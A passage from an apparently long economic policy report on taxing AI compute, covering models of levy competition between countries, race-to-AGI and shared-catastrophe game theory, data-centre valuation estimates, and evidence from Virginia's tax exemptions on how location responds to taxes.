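| Two countries, fixed supply | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | Any common rate |
| Two countries, supply responds | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Ten countries, supply responds | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 10 |

In the middle row, a country that raises its levy by one loses three quarters of a unit of compute, and each unit lost reduces its revenue by the amount of the levy. World compute falls by half a unit, which spares the country's residents a harm of 0.5. The lost revenue equals the avoided harm when the levy is 0.5 divided by 0.75, or about 0.67. If both countries raised their levies by one together, each would lose only half a unit of compute and the world total would fall by one unit. Each country would then gain from further joint increases until the levy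 reached 2.

A little algebra turns the long formula into a short rule:

levy = h × (1 − β × leakage)

Leakage is one third with two countries and about 47% with ten. Ogawa and Wildasin's result is the special case in which leakage is 100%.

The rule also shows how much of the shortfall is due to compute being mobile. If compute could not move, each of the two countries would charge 1, the full harm to its own residents, and would still ignore the harm to the other. Mobility lowers the levy from 1 to 0.67. Three quarters of the total shortfall of 1.33 therefore comes from free-riding, and only a quarter from the fear of losing compute. With ten countries, free-riding accounts for 9 of the missing 9.47. Stopping data centres from moving would therefore raise a levy on global harm only slightly unless countries also agreed to count the harm they do to one another.

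A levy that is too low can still be worth having, because the first compute it removes is the least valuable. If supply and demand keep responding at the same rate, the two-country levy achieves 56% of the possible gain despite being a third of the efficient levy, and the ten-country levy achieves about 10%. The ten-country case looks so bad partly because each added country brings more victims, which raises the total harm from 2 to 10 per unit. If ten countries instead shared a total harm of 2 per unit, the efficient levy would stay at 2, but each country would charge only about 0.11.

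Researchers disagree about how much the supply of capital responds. Eichner and Runkel cite elasticity estimates ranging from close to zero to more than one. Those estimates are for capital in general, and chips may behave differently. Over a few months, the world's supply of chips is roughly fixed at what factories have already made, which is close to Ogawa and Wildasin's case. Over several years, chipmakers can build or cancel factories, so Eichner and Runkel's case fits better.

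### What the results take for granted

In both models, governments can raise any amount of money through a head tax, so they use the levy only to reduce harm. Without a head tax, the loss in the standard model returns, even if supply is fixed and the harm is global. The conclusion that a zero levy causes no loss is therefore fair only where a government has other good taxes.

The models also assume that a unit of capital does equal harm wherever it is. Suppose instead that five countries use coal power and five use hydropower, and that a data centre harms every country by 3 if it runs on coal and by 1 if it runs on hydropower. Moving one from coal to hydropower saves 2 in each of the ten countries, or 20 altogether, so the levy should be 20 higher in the coal countries. But each government counts only the harm to its own residents. If total compute is fixed and departing data centres spread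 evenly over the other countries, the levy is only just over 2 higher in the coal countries, so too many data centres run on coal.

Ogawa and Wildasin acknowledge that their proof fails in such cases, but argue that the loss is modest when its assumptions are nearly right. Those assumptions may not be nearly right for the more serious harms from AI. The risk of someone stealing or misusing a powerful model depends on who runs the data centre and how well they guard it, and a country that attracts operators with a low levy may also inspect them less.

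Ogawa and Wildasin let countries differ in their tastes and technology, but Eichner and Runkel assume identical countries. Suppose instead that in the two-country example all the harm falls on the residents of one country, at 2 per unit of compute in either country. Solving the example again gives a levy of about 1.17 in that country and 0.17 in the other, while the efficient levy is 2 in both. The average levy is still 0.67, so total compute is the same as before, but half a unit has needlessly moved to the unharmed country. The unharmed country still charges a levy because it now hosts more compute than its residents own, and a levy lowers the return it pays to foreign owners.

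*Can decentralized planning really achieve first-best in the presence of environmental spillovers?* (Fell and Kaffine, 2014) showed that the efficiency result also requires that nobody retires capital and that each unit of capital always does the same harm. Neither assumption is safe for compute. An owner can switch off old chips when a levy on electricity exceeds what they earn, so the amount of running compute can fall even if chip production doesn't change. An operator can also reduce the harm per chip by buying cleaner power or screening customers. Once Fell and Kaffine allow for retirement and for spending on cleaner production, separate governments generally do not reach the outcome that a single planner would choose. *Global emissions, regulatory competition and excess entry* (Ogawa and Wang, 2025) studies industries that attract more firms than is efficient. If a levy affects how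 many firms enter as well as where they locate, it can also change total compute that way.

Governments can also compete by loosening their rules. In Yamagishi's model, each of two countries chooses a levy and how much harm to permit per unit of capital, and firms pay for any reduction in harm. Total capital is fixed, as in Ogawa and Wildasin's model, but the rules are still too loose in most cases. Suppose a safety rule costs 1.5 per data centre and reduces the harm by 1 in each country. The rule is worth having because it saves 2 in total, but the country that imposes it gets only 1 of that, less than the 1.5 it costs. Yamagishi also finds that rules can be too strict if the deciding voter owns more capital than average.

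The models so far assume that capital belongs to many small owners. In *Strategic Environmental Policy and the Mobility of Firms* (Richter, Runkel and Schmidt, 2019), the polluters are a few large companies that can influence prices, which is closer to the AI industry. Taxes are efficient if the harm is local but too low if it crosses borders. In the cross-border case, they are lower than if the two countries did not trade and ignored each other's pollution, and they fall further if companies can move. Mobility does not lower taxes further under perfect competition, because companies that earn no after-tax profit in either country have no reason to move for a lower tax. Large AI profits could therefore make undercutting worse.

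### Rivalry and subsidies

A government may want compute for reasons other than revenue. If it thinks military or economic power will go to the country with the most capable AI, every data centre that leaves is a loss, and a greater loss if it moves to a rival country.

Suppose each government in the two-country example would also pay 1 for every unit by which its compute exceeds its rival's. The equilibrium levy falls from 0.67 to −0.67, which is a subsidy. Both governments pay it and neither gets ahead, while the world has more of the compute that harms them both. If a unit of lead is worth only 0.5, the equilibrium levy is zero. Acting together, the governments would still choose a levy of 2, because one country's gain from being ahead cancels out the other's loss from being behind.

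Some governments already subsidise compute. Shenzhen has a programme worth 500 million yuan a year that covers up to half of companies' compute costs, and Beijing's city government spends 100 million, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026). Shanghai and Chengdu have similar schemes. These cities could be competing with one another for companies, so the payments don't show that rivalry between countries is the motive. A subsidy could also be worthwhile without any rival. In the paper's model, consumers gain more than the subsidy costs if compute and data preparation are cheap enough to begin with.

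Profit from exports gives governments another reason to keep taxes low. Richter and colleagues trace this argument to James Brander and Barbara Spencer, who in 1985 considered companies from two countries selling all their output in a third. A government that helps its own company can increase that company's share of the foreign market and shift some of the rival's profit to it. American and Chinese companies selling AI services to the rest of the world are in roughly this position. The argument is strongest against a location-based levy, which raises the cost of serving foreign customers from home. Faivre and Cen also find that taxes tied to domestic infrastructure threaten competitiveness most. A use-based levy would apply equally to domestic and foreign suppliers in the home market and would not apply to exports.

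Whether rivalry or ignored harm does more to speed up AI matters for policy. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the two effects for companies rather than governments. In the model, three companies choose how much of their compute to devote to making models more capable. Reaching the goal early improves a company's chance of a commercial prize, but hurrying adds to a risk of catastrophe that all three share. With invented but plausible numbers, the companies get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months when they race, compared with 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. The probability of catastrophe is 75% in the race and about 4% under the rule.

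Gan estimates that the contest for the prize explains about 65% of that difference in risk and that the ignored harm explains the rest. The contest's share falls to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25%. Both figures depend on an assumed speed for the companies. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that they choose that speed, which means the contest's share includes whatever the other forces can't explain. If he is roughly right, though, a levy equal to the harm would not slow a race to the efficient pace, because it would not change the prize. Restraint by one company also achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

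Winning a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas) may be worth less than governments believe. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner could completely dominate the loser, and they conclude that racing is in nobody's interest. In the two-country example, a lower value on being ahead means a smaller subsidy, or none. But governments act on their beliefs, so a mistaken belief in a decisive advantage would lower levies just as much as a correct one.

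### When a shared catastrophe drops out of the choice

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a large danger might have no effect on whether rivals hold back. Tan considers two countries that are close to deploying AGI. Whichever deploys first takes most or all of the prize, but if the system turns out to be unsafe, both suffer equally.

Let V be the value of the prize, S the share of it that goes to the country that comes second, and I the cost of deploying. The system is safe with probability π, and an unsafe one costs each country D. The leader can expect

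(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the follower can expect

SπV − (1 − π)D

The term for catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. When a country compares leading with following, it subtracts one from the other and the term disappears. Leading is better whenever V is greater than

I / [(1 − 2S)π]

which does not contain D.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and goes entirely to the winner, deploying costs 10, the system is 80% likely to be safe, and a catastrophe would cost each country 1,000. The leader expects to lose 130 and the follower expects to lose 200. Each would rather lead, so one of them deploys, although both would be better off if neither did. A prize of 12.5 is enough for this to happen. A country with no rival that weighed the risk to itself would deploy only if the prize reached 262.5, and a planner who counted both countries' losses would deploy only if it reached 512.5.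 Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 262.5 the "suicide region". If a catastrophe would cost each country 10,000 instead of 1,000, the range still starts at 12.5 but extends to 2,512.5.

Tan's reasoning is close to Ogawa and Wildasin's. In Ogawa and Wildasin's model, global harm doesn't affect the levy a government sets, because compute that leaves does the same harm elsewhere. In Tan's, the risk of catastrophe doesn't affect a country's choice, because if it holds a system back, the other country deploys it at the same risk. Both models in effect assume 100% leakage. Ogawa and Wildasin's governments lose nothing by acting separately, because total compute is fixed whatever they do, but Tan's countries could avoid the risk by agreeing not to deploy.

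The cancellation therefore depends on the rival deploying whatever the other country does. Suppose that in the numerical example there is some chance that if one country waits, the other never deploys. Leading is worth 70 more than following, before counting that chance, and deploying brings an expected loss of 200 from catastrophe. Waiting is then the better choice if it has more than a 35% chance of preventing deployment. If the loss from a catastrophe is 10,000, the expected loss rises to 2,000 and the threshold falls to 3.5%. The size of the danger therefore matters when waiting might stop the rival, and the greater the danger, the smaller the chance of success needed to justify waiting.

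Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the model describes the end of a race already under way. He contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two countries decide beforehand whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint can hold if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan also contrasts his case with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike has a good chance of surviving, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

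*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that fear can stop a race. Two states choose between pausing and racing, which is assumed to carry a 15% risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe would be bad enough relative to the value of winning, each state prefers to pause whatever the other does. If it would be somewhat less bad, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do so. Racing is hardest to avoid when the two are nearly level. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up. A levy high enough to slow the leader could have the same effect.

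*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at any time and observe each other. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the risk is low, both firms race. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium, and at high risk racing no longer is. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced and by 5% if they kept pace with safety research. Restraint would then be more profitable for both if racing carried a constant risk of disaster above 5% a year.

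This contradicts Tan's conclusion because the leader's pause reduces the danger at least until the other firm catches up, and by then the other firm has reason to pause too. Pausing works less well if firms can hide what they have built. The longer a new system stays secret, the larger the lead a firm can gain before its rival responds.

Beliefs about safety can make the catastrophe matter again in Tan's own model, but they can also push a country to deploy sooner. If a country thinks its system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, it believes that letting the rival go first adds 10 percentage points to the risk. If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, going first is worth an extra 100, so the more the country fears a catastrophe, the sooner it deploys. If it thought its rival's system was the safer one, the same fear would make it hold back.

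Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is to share the prize. Giving the follower half removes the advantage of going first, and in the example a share of about 49% is enough to make the deployment decision match the planner's. The second is a penalty for unsafe deployment that only the leader pays. It does not cancel out, because the follower's payoff has no matching term. To match the planner's choice, the penalty must be twice the loss one country would suffer in the catastrophe. Tan accepts that nobody could post that much against global ruin, but a smaller penalty still raises the prize needed to trigger deployment.

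A compute levy could work like a smaller penalty, since only the company that deploys would owe it. In the example, any levy above 70 would persuade a company in the leader's position to wait. A government with authority over both companies can impose the levy on both. But if the companies are under rival governments, each government has to restrain its own company while the other's may deploy. The levy also costs the country as a whole nothing, because its own treasury receives the payment. Each government then has the same reason to waive the levy that its company had to deploy.

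## How firms respond to levies: models and estimates

In theory, whether competing compute levies cause a race to the bottom depends largely on how much compute leaves a country that raises its levy, and how much of that compute is then never built rather than built abroad. Compute levies are too new for researchers to have measured either. They have come closest to measuring the first, by calculating how various costs affect the value of a data centre and by studying how often tax breaks change where companies build.

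### What a data centre is worth in ten countries

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre full of Nvidia's GB200 chips in each of ten countries: the United States, Canada, Germany, France, Finland, the United Kingdom, India, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and Australia. All three authors work at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. They want democracies to host more of the world's compute, but they advise against using tax cuts to attract it.

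The model values the data centre by adding up twelve years of revenue, subtracting costs and taxes, and adding a final value for the business of eight times its average yearly earnings. Future money is discounted at about 6% a year after inflation. Each chip initially rents for $10 an hour and is in use 70% of the time. Rents fall as better chips come out, and the company replaces its chips every four years. In the United States, the data centre earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity and is worth roughly $10 billion over its life.

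| Change to the American data centre | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opens a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Opens six months late | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Opens three months late | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers paying 60% of it | $172 million |
| Company can no longer deduct equipment costs at once | $61 million |

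A year's delay costs much less than a year's revenue because the company also buys its chips a year later. It still costs more than a doubling of the electricity price, since electricity costs less than 5% of revenue in the model. Land and construction labour also matter little, because chips and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80% of the upfront cost. This equipment costs about the same everywhere.

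The ranking of countries therefore follows building times closely. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that projects take about 22 months from approval to first operation in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. The Emirates rank first, with a data centre worth 3.5% more than one in the United States, and Germany ranks last. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second place to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. A data centre in any of those four countries is worth at most about 5.5% less than an American one, so an American tax that cost a project more than about $550 million would also drop the United States to fifth.

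These results support sceptics who doubt that a small levy would move much compute, but they do not show that tax is irrelevant. Losing state incentives costs over 60% as much as a year's delay. The model also omits a tax holiday that India has offered to foreign companies using its data centres. In an optimistic case, the savings could lift India above the United States.

The model's ranking of countries is less reliable than its estimates of losses within one country, because it assumes the same revenue everywhere. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked this assumption against the prices that Google and Amazon charge for similar chips, most countries fell within a 10% band, but South Korea was 23% higher. They also calculate that 5% more revenue raises a data centre's value by about 8.5%. A 10% price difference would then change the value by about 17%, three times the effect of a year's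 delay, so differences they treat as minor could reorder the whole ranking.

Building times are also uncertain. The model's estimate for the United States starts from Epoch AI's records of large projects, which took an average of 25 months when they waited for the grid and 13 when they brought their own power. It raises these figures to 30 and 18 months, because queues are lengthening and the recorded projects may be unusually fast, and then averages them. The estimate for India's grid rests mainly on two projects by one company. The model also counts time in whole years, which is why a six-month delay costs well over half as much as a one-year delay.

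A model like this estimates the value of a project, but it can't predict what the company would decide. If a levy lowers the value of an American data centre from $10 billion to $9.5 billion, the company may build it anyway because it is still a very good investment, or it may choose Finland if Finland is now slightly better and has a site ready. The model also has no limit on how many data centres a country can take, so it can't be used to estimate how many would move abroad.

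### Three levies on the same scale

The same model can be used to compare roughly how heavy different levies are. Hebous and Vernon-Lin's *Carbon Emissions from AI and Crypto Are Surging and Tax Policy Can Help*, written for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in 2024, puts the electricity tax needed to curb data centres' emissions at 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 5.2 cents if the cost of air pollution is included. A 100-megawatt data centre at full load uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, so the lower rate comes to about $28 million.

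Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that American data centres pay 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Doubling that price costs a project $441 million over its life, so a levy of 3.2 cents, which raises the price by 43%, costs about $188 million. The 5.2-cent rate costs about $306 million. An electricity levy would have to reach about 9 cents, more than the price of the electricity itself, to cost as much as a year's delay.

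A one-off charge of 2% on hardware is lighter, at about $29 million to $90 million. The lower figure scales down the model's server tariff, which raises the buyer's price by 12% and costs $172 million. It may be too low, because the tariff applies only to servers assembled in Taiwan. The higher figure is based on an estimate by the investment firm New Street Research, cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, that computing equipment loses about seven times as much value each year as the data centre spends on electricity. With a yearly electricity bill of $66 million and chips that last four years, the equipment would cost about $1.8 billion. A 2% charge on that, paid again each time the company replaces its chips, would cost about $90 million in present value. If the government charged 2% of the purchase price *every year*, as with a property tax, the range would rise to $105 million to $330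 million.

A levy of 10% of revenue is far heavier. A company with revenue of $200 million a month would pay $240 million in its first year at full capacity, and $2.9 billion over twelve years if revenue stayed at that level. But the rent on each chip falls as it ages, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues think monthly revenue could drop into the tens of millions before the company replaces its chips. If monthly revenue averaged $200 million in the first year, then $125 million, $80 million and $50 million, the company would pay $546 million over the four years instead of $960 million. Repeated for three generations of chips and discounted to the date of approval, the payments would total $1.1 billion, or about $0.9 billion if the company can deduct the levy from profits taxed at 21%.

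This leaves out the levy's effect on the value of the business after twelve years. In the Carnegie model, which includes that later value, 5% more revenue adds 8.5% to the project's value. If lost revenue reduces the value at the same rate, a 10% levy would cost about $1.7 billion.

| Levy | Loss of value | Delay that costs about as much |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of hardware, paid at purchase | $30 million to $90 million | Two to seven weeks |
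| 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour | $190 million | Three months |
| 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour | $305 million | Five months |
| 3% of revenue | $260 million to $510 million | Four months to almost a year |
| 10% of revenue | $0.9 billion to $1.7 billion | A year and a half or more |

Of these levies, only the 10% levy on revenue would reduce the data centre's value by more than a year's delay would. If the United States alone charged it, the data centre would lose between 9 and 17% of its value, enough to put the United States behind at least five of the other nine countries. The 3% levy is close to what the Senate staff propose. Their view that it would not end the building boom is plausible while data centres are so profitable, but at the top of the estimated range it would cost a project nearly as much as a year's delay in a queue.

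A government can also offset a levy by making projects faster. If it cut the wait for power by three months, it could charge 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour and leave the investor almost exactly as well off as before. As with the scarce sites discussed earlier, the levy would take part of the value of a quick connection. A country where data centres already wait three and a half years for power has less of that value to tax.

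Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that tax rates matter more when profits are high, because there is more profit to tax, while power costs matter more when margins are thin. An electricity levy that companies barely notice today could therefore become a heavy burden if chip rents fell, even at the same rate.

### How often a tax break decides the location

Researchers have studied tax breaks, which work like levies in reverse, to find out how many companies would leave because of a levy. Virginia has exempted large data centres from sales tax on their equipment since 2010. In *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), the state legislature's auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), calculated that the exemption initially saves $9 million to $15.5 million on a typical building, or about 4 to 5% of the $250 million to $325 million it costs to build and equip. The owner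 saves again whenever it replaces the equipment, usually every five years. Across the state, companies saved $928 million in the 2023 financial year.

All twelve data-centre companies and developers interviewed by JLARC's staff said that letting the exemption expire in 2035 would make it harder for Virginia to attract new data centres and keep existing ones. JLARC concluded that growth would probably slow and might eventually stop or reverse, but it called the exemption's influence "impossible to precisely determine". According to George Mason University's *Data Center Academic Report* (2022), industry experts believed that many developers would stop considering Virginia at all without the exemption.

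The locations of American data centres give some support to this view. JLARC found that every leading market, except those in California and northern New Jersey, was in a state that exempts data centres from sales tax or has no sales tax. Those two markets were relatively small, given how close they are to Silicon Valley and New York's banks. But California also takes longer to approve projects than Texas, so sales tax may not be the reason its market is small.

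There is contrary evidence within Virginia. In 2020 the state lowered the exemption's requirements in economically distressed areas from $150 million of investment and 50 jobs to $75 million and 10 jobs. Very few data centres have qualified under the new terms. Many of these areas lack high-voltage lines or large flat sites, and a tax break could not make up for that. Mecklenburg County, also far from Northern Virginia, attracted Microsoft mainly because it had a suitable site ready when the company was looking.

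Bartik (2018) covered industries of every kind. In *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, he reviewed 34 estimates from 30 studies of how often an incentive changes a company's decision. He concluded that typical incentives probably change the decisions of between 2% and 25% of the companies that receive them. He also found that many of the studies were biased towards overstating the effect.

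Official estimates for data centres are far higher. JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019) judged Virginia's exemption "relatively effective". But according to the Thomas Jefferson Institute, a Virginia think tank, the economists behind JLARC's analysis *assumed* that incentives were 90% responsible for bringing data centres to the state, compared with 10% for some other incentives. According to TIME, a Georgia study likewise implied that essentially all of the state's data-centre business would vanish without its tax break. Bartik told the magazine that Georgia would have attracted some data centres anyway.

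The estimated cost of attracting a data centre depends heavily on what percentage of them came because of the tax break. Suppose a state gives ten data centres a tax break worth $10 million each. If 90% came because of it, the state attracted nine at a cost of about $11 million each. If only 10% did, it attracted one at a cost of $100 million. The state has ten data centres in either case, so counting them doesn't show which percentage is right.

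Data centres probably respond more than Bartik's average company. They spend most of their money on equipment that costs the same everywhere, so a sales tax of 6 or 7% on that equipment is one of the larger costs a state can change. A building of 250,000 square feet needs only about 50 full-time workers, so local differences in wages and skills matter less than they would to a factory with a large workforce. The exemption from sales tax is also generous. It cost Virginia an estimated $683 million in state revenue in 2023, while the state's next largest incentive cost $74 million.

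The interviews probably overstate the effect, however. Companies that save hundreds of millions of dollars a year have a strong incentive to say they would leave without the exemption. Some may be right, but a legislature has no easy way to tell which. A company can also truthfully call a tax break a key factor in choosing its site even if it would have chosen the same site without it.

The effect of dropping an exemption also depends on what other states do. JLARC counted 34 states with a sales tax exemption for data centres and four more with no sales tax. A tax break that common gives a state little advantage, but a state that dropped it alone would be at a disadvantage to most others. If every state dropped it together, data centres would have little reason to move between them. Estimates of what one state would lose are therefore a poor guide to the effect of a national levy, which a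 company can't escape by moving to another state.

Bartik thinks better estimates would need data on how incentives change over time across comparable areas. Virginia's counties offer one possible comparison because they tax computer equipment at very different rates. JLARC calculated that a data centre with $150 million of equipment would pay $10.8 million over five years in one county and $0.4 million in another. But some counties cut their rates because they were struggling to attract data centres, so a simple comparison could make low taxes look ineffective even if they helped.

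In the Carnegie model, losing state incentives costs $338 million, and an electricity levy of 3.2 cents costs $188 million. If companies respond in proportion to these costs, the levy would have roughly 56% of the effect of losing the incentives.

| Share of projects that state incentives decide | Share that a 3.2-cent levy in one state would drive out |
|---|---|
| 2% (Bartik's low figure) | About 1% |
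| 25% (Bartik's high figure) | About 14% |
| 90% (the assumption for Virginia) | About 50% |

The figures in the right-hand column are only illustrative, because Bartik's range covers incentives of many sizes. They still show that how companies would respond to a levy is more uncertain than what it would cost them. A state that lost 1% of its projects could largely ignore its neighbours' rates, while one that lost half would be in a ruinous race to the bottom.

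### What can move, and when

A levy affects a data centre's building, power connection, chips and computing jobs at different speeds.

Computing jobs can move within minutes. Pan, Alexakis and Konstantinou (2026), in *The Cheap Hours Don't Stay Cheap*, simulated eleven data-centre sites in Texas belonging to six operators. Each operator could send jobs to whichever of its sites had the cheapest electricity, without moving any buildings or chips. Moving jobs between sites cut total electricity spending by 13.3%, letting jobs wait for cheaper hours cut it by 10.4%, and doing both cut it by 17.6%.

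Pan and colleagues also compared electricity prices across the country. In July 2025, wholesale power cost on average about $34 per megawatt-hour more in New York than in Texas. They expect that an operator with sites in both places would send almost all its flexible work to Texas. A levy at the IMF authors' 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $32 per megawatt-hour, would create nearly the same gap between two places with otherwise equal prices.

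This kind of avoidance needs spare machines at the untaxed site. When the operators in the simulation could shift work freely in both place and time, their combined summer demand peaked 29% higher than when they ignored prices. Owners of AI chips can't afford to keep that much capacity idle. By the Carnegie model's figures, the 100-megawatt data centre holds about 39,000 chips, each of which uses roughly 19 cents of electricity an hour and rents for $10 an hour when new. The levy would add 8 cents an hour, which is enough for an operator to run a job elsewhere but not enough for it to leave a chip idle.

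A levy seldom closes a finished data centre, because the company has already paid for the building and the chips and will keep them running as long as they earn more than they cost to run. If monthly revenue fell to $50 million, each chip would still rent for about $2.50 an hour, while electricity and the levy together would cost 27 cents. An electricity levy can make owners retire old chips early, as Fell and Kaffine's theory allows, but at this rate it would affect only chips that had lost nearly all their value.

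A data centre's owner faces its next real decision when the chips wear out. Computing equipment makes up most of the upfront cost, so every four or five years the owner decides whether to make most of the investment again. It could put the new chips in another country, but it would leave behind a building with a working power connection, the scarcest thing in the industry, and another company would probably take the building over. JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission, thought the state might lose some existing data centres if it taxed equipment more heavily, but that Northern Virginia's other attractions would reduce this risk.

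Data centres are hard to move once built, so companies try to plan far ahead. According to JLARC, they typically compare costs over 15 to 20 years, and George Mason University found that in 2022 they were already worried about an exemption expiring in 2035. A government that surprises them with a levy can collect it from finished data centres for years with little loss, but the damage to its reputation may deter companies that have not yet built. A study of the first year or two after a levy would miss most of this deterrent effect.

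New sites for training are the easiest to place abroad, since no user is waiting for a response. JLARC thought that even Virginia's remote counties, which cannot attract data centres that have to be near customers, might compete for training sites. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes training as far less tied to location than running models for users, which needs less network capacity when the servers are nearby.

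Security, however, is a reason not to move training abroad. A training centre holds the developer's most valuable secrets, including the finished model, and a host government could demand access to them or use its control of the site as leverage. It could also be unable to protect the site. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data-centre facilities in the Middle East. Training compute is physically the easiest to move, but the United States has the most reason to keep it at home, so a levy might not decide its location.

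The balance between training models and running them may affect how mobile the tax base is. Brookings cites a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that running models will use more energy than training them from 2027, although Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute considered the trend unclear in a 2025 report. If McKinsey is right, firms will have a reason to keep more compute near users, to reduce delays. But some uses don't need fast responses. A person chatting with a model notices a half-second delay, whereas a company whose AI agents check software overnight does not.

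Ma (2026), in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, reviews research on how developers choose sites. Ma gives most weight to power, closely followed by fibre connections, with tax incentives further down alongside land costs and permits. American data centres have also clustered in the same places for decades. Such rankings of site factors are a fair guide to which sites are feasible, but they can understate the effect of tax. When every site on a developer's shortlist has power and fibre, a lower-ranked factor such as tax may decide between them.

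### Whether the world would build less

Everything so far concerns where compute goes. For a levy meant to reduce cross-border harm, the total amount of compute matters more than its location, and that total falls only if both users and suppliers respond to price.

Different levies would raise prices for users by very different amounts. If suppliers pass on the whole levy, an electricity levy of 3.2 cents adds 8 cents to a $10 chip-hour, or less than 1%, while a levy of 10% of revenue adds about 11%, because the seller has to charge $11.11 to keep $10. The effect on use depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%.

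| Elasticity of demand | Fall in use, electricity levy | Fall in use, 10% revenue levy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 19% |

Even the larger falls are small compared with the industry's growth. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI found, the world's raw computing capacity makes up a 10% loss in about six weeks. With a levy at these rates, total capacity would still grow, but it would be lower than without the levy.

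It is hard to tell which row of the table is closest to the truth. The enormous fall in AI prices and the surge in use are weak evidence of a very high elasticity, because models also became far more capable over the same years, and people would have used them more even at a constant price. Switching between sellers is also a misleading guide, because customers can leave one seller for a cheaper rival, but a levy on all sellers leaves no cheaper rival to switch to. One seller's customers are therefore likely to respond to price much more strongly than AI use as a whole does.

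Compute can also fall by more than the use of AI does. If chips become more expensive, a seller can answer simple questions with a smaller model, and its customers may hardly notice. Spending on training, by contrast, depends on the profits a developer expects from a future model. If the developer believes that the best model will win most of the market, a 10% increase in the cost of training may not change its plans.

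On the supply side, shortages of power and equipment currently limit what companies can build. A Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that anyone who has power for a chip will find customers, "whatever the power costs". In 2023 a new power source took an average of five years to connect to the American grid, up from less than two years between 2000 and 2007. In North America, large transformers take more than two years to arrive, and sometimes five. Companies waiting for power or transformers already know that a data centre would be profitable at today's prices.

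The effect of a levy depends on whether chips or power is scarcer. Suppose chips are scarce and several countries have power to spare. If one country charges a levy, chips it would have received go to the others, chip factories still sell everything they can make, and the world's total compute does not change. This is close to Ogawa and Wildasin's fixed-supply case, with leakage near 100%.

A levy that would be easy to avoid if chips were scarce would be hard to avoid if power connections were scarce everywhere and chips were plentiful. In that case, a company that gives up its connection in the taxing country cannot get another elsewhere, so it stays and accepts a lower profit. If it does leave, the next company in the queue takes its place. Little compute moves, and the government collects the levy from profits that the shortage created. But if the levy is higher than those profits, the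 connection goes unused and the world's total compute falls.

The length of the queue for data-centre power is a poor measure of demand. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that, according to industry insiders, two thirds of requests disappear when developers have to pay a small fee. Most of those requests are probably duplicates or speculative, so a government that introduced a levy and saw its queue shrink by two thirds might have lost hardly any real projects.

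Supply will respond more as time passes. Pan and colleagues cite the International Energy Agency's projection that data centres' electricity use will rise from about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. About half of data centres' electricity in 2030 would then power computing that did not exist in 2025, and companies can still change their plans for much of that computing. Developers of around 30% of planned American data centres expect to generate some of their own power, which would make the sites less dependent on the grid. Chipmakers will also have had time to build more factories.

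Ma's own statistical analysis suggests that local power supply may be slow to catch up. In American counties from 2010 to 2024, a 2.7-fold increase in data-centre floor area was associated with only about 3 megawatts more new generating capacity, or about 2 when extreme values were given less weight. New capacity seemed to rise sharply three years after a county's first data centre, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no increase. Data centres can also draw power from plants in other counties, so these figures are a poor guide to how much the whole grid can expand.

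If the shortages do ease, the same levy will have a larger effect later than at first. A government that introduced one now might see no data centres leave and no fall in construction, and conclude that it could safely raise the rate. But once power and chips were easier to get, companies would have more countries to choose from and lower profits from which to pay the levy.

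## What American states and Canadian provinces have done

American states have competed for data centres for more than a decade, and Canadian provinces have recently joined them. Their policies are the fullest record of what governments do when compute can move elsewhere.

States differ from nations in two ways that have opposite effects on competition for compute. Compute should move more easily between states than between countries, because a company that builds in Ohio instead of Virginia keeps the same currency, much of the same law and the same access to imported chips. But a state competes only for jobs and tax revenue, and has no reason to fear that a military rival will get the compute it loses, because the data centre stays in the United States.

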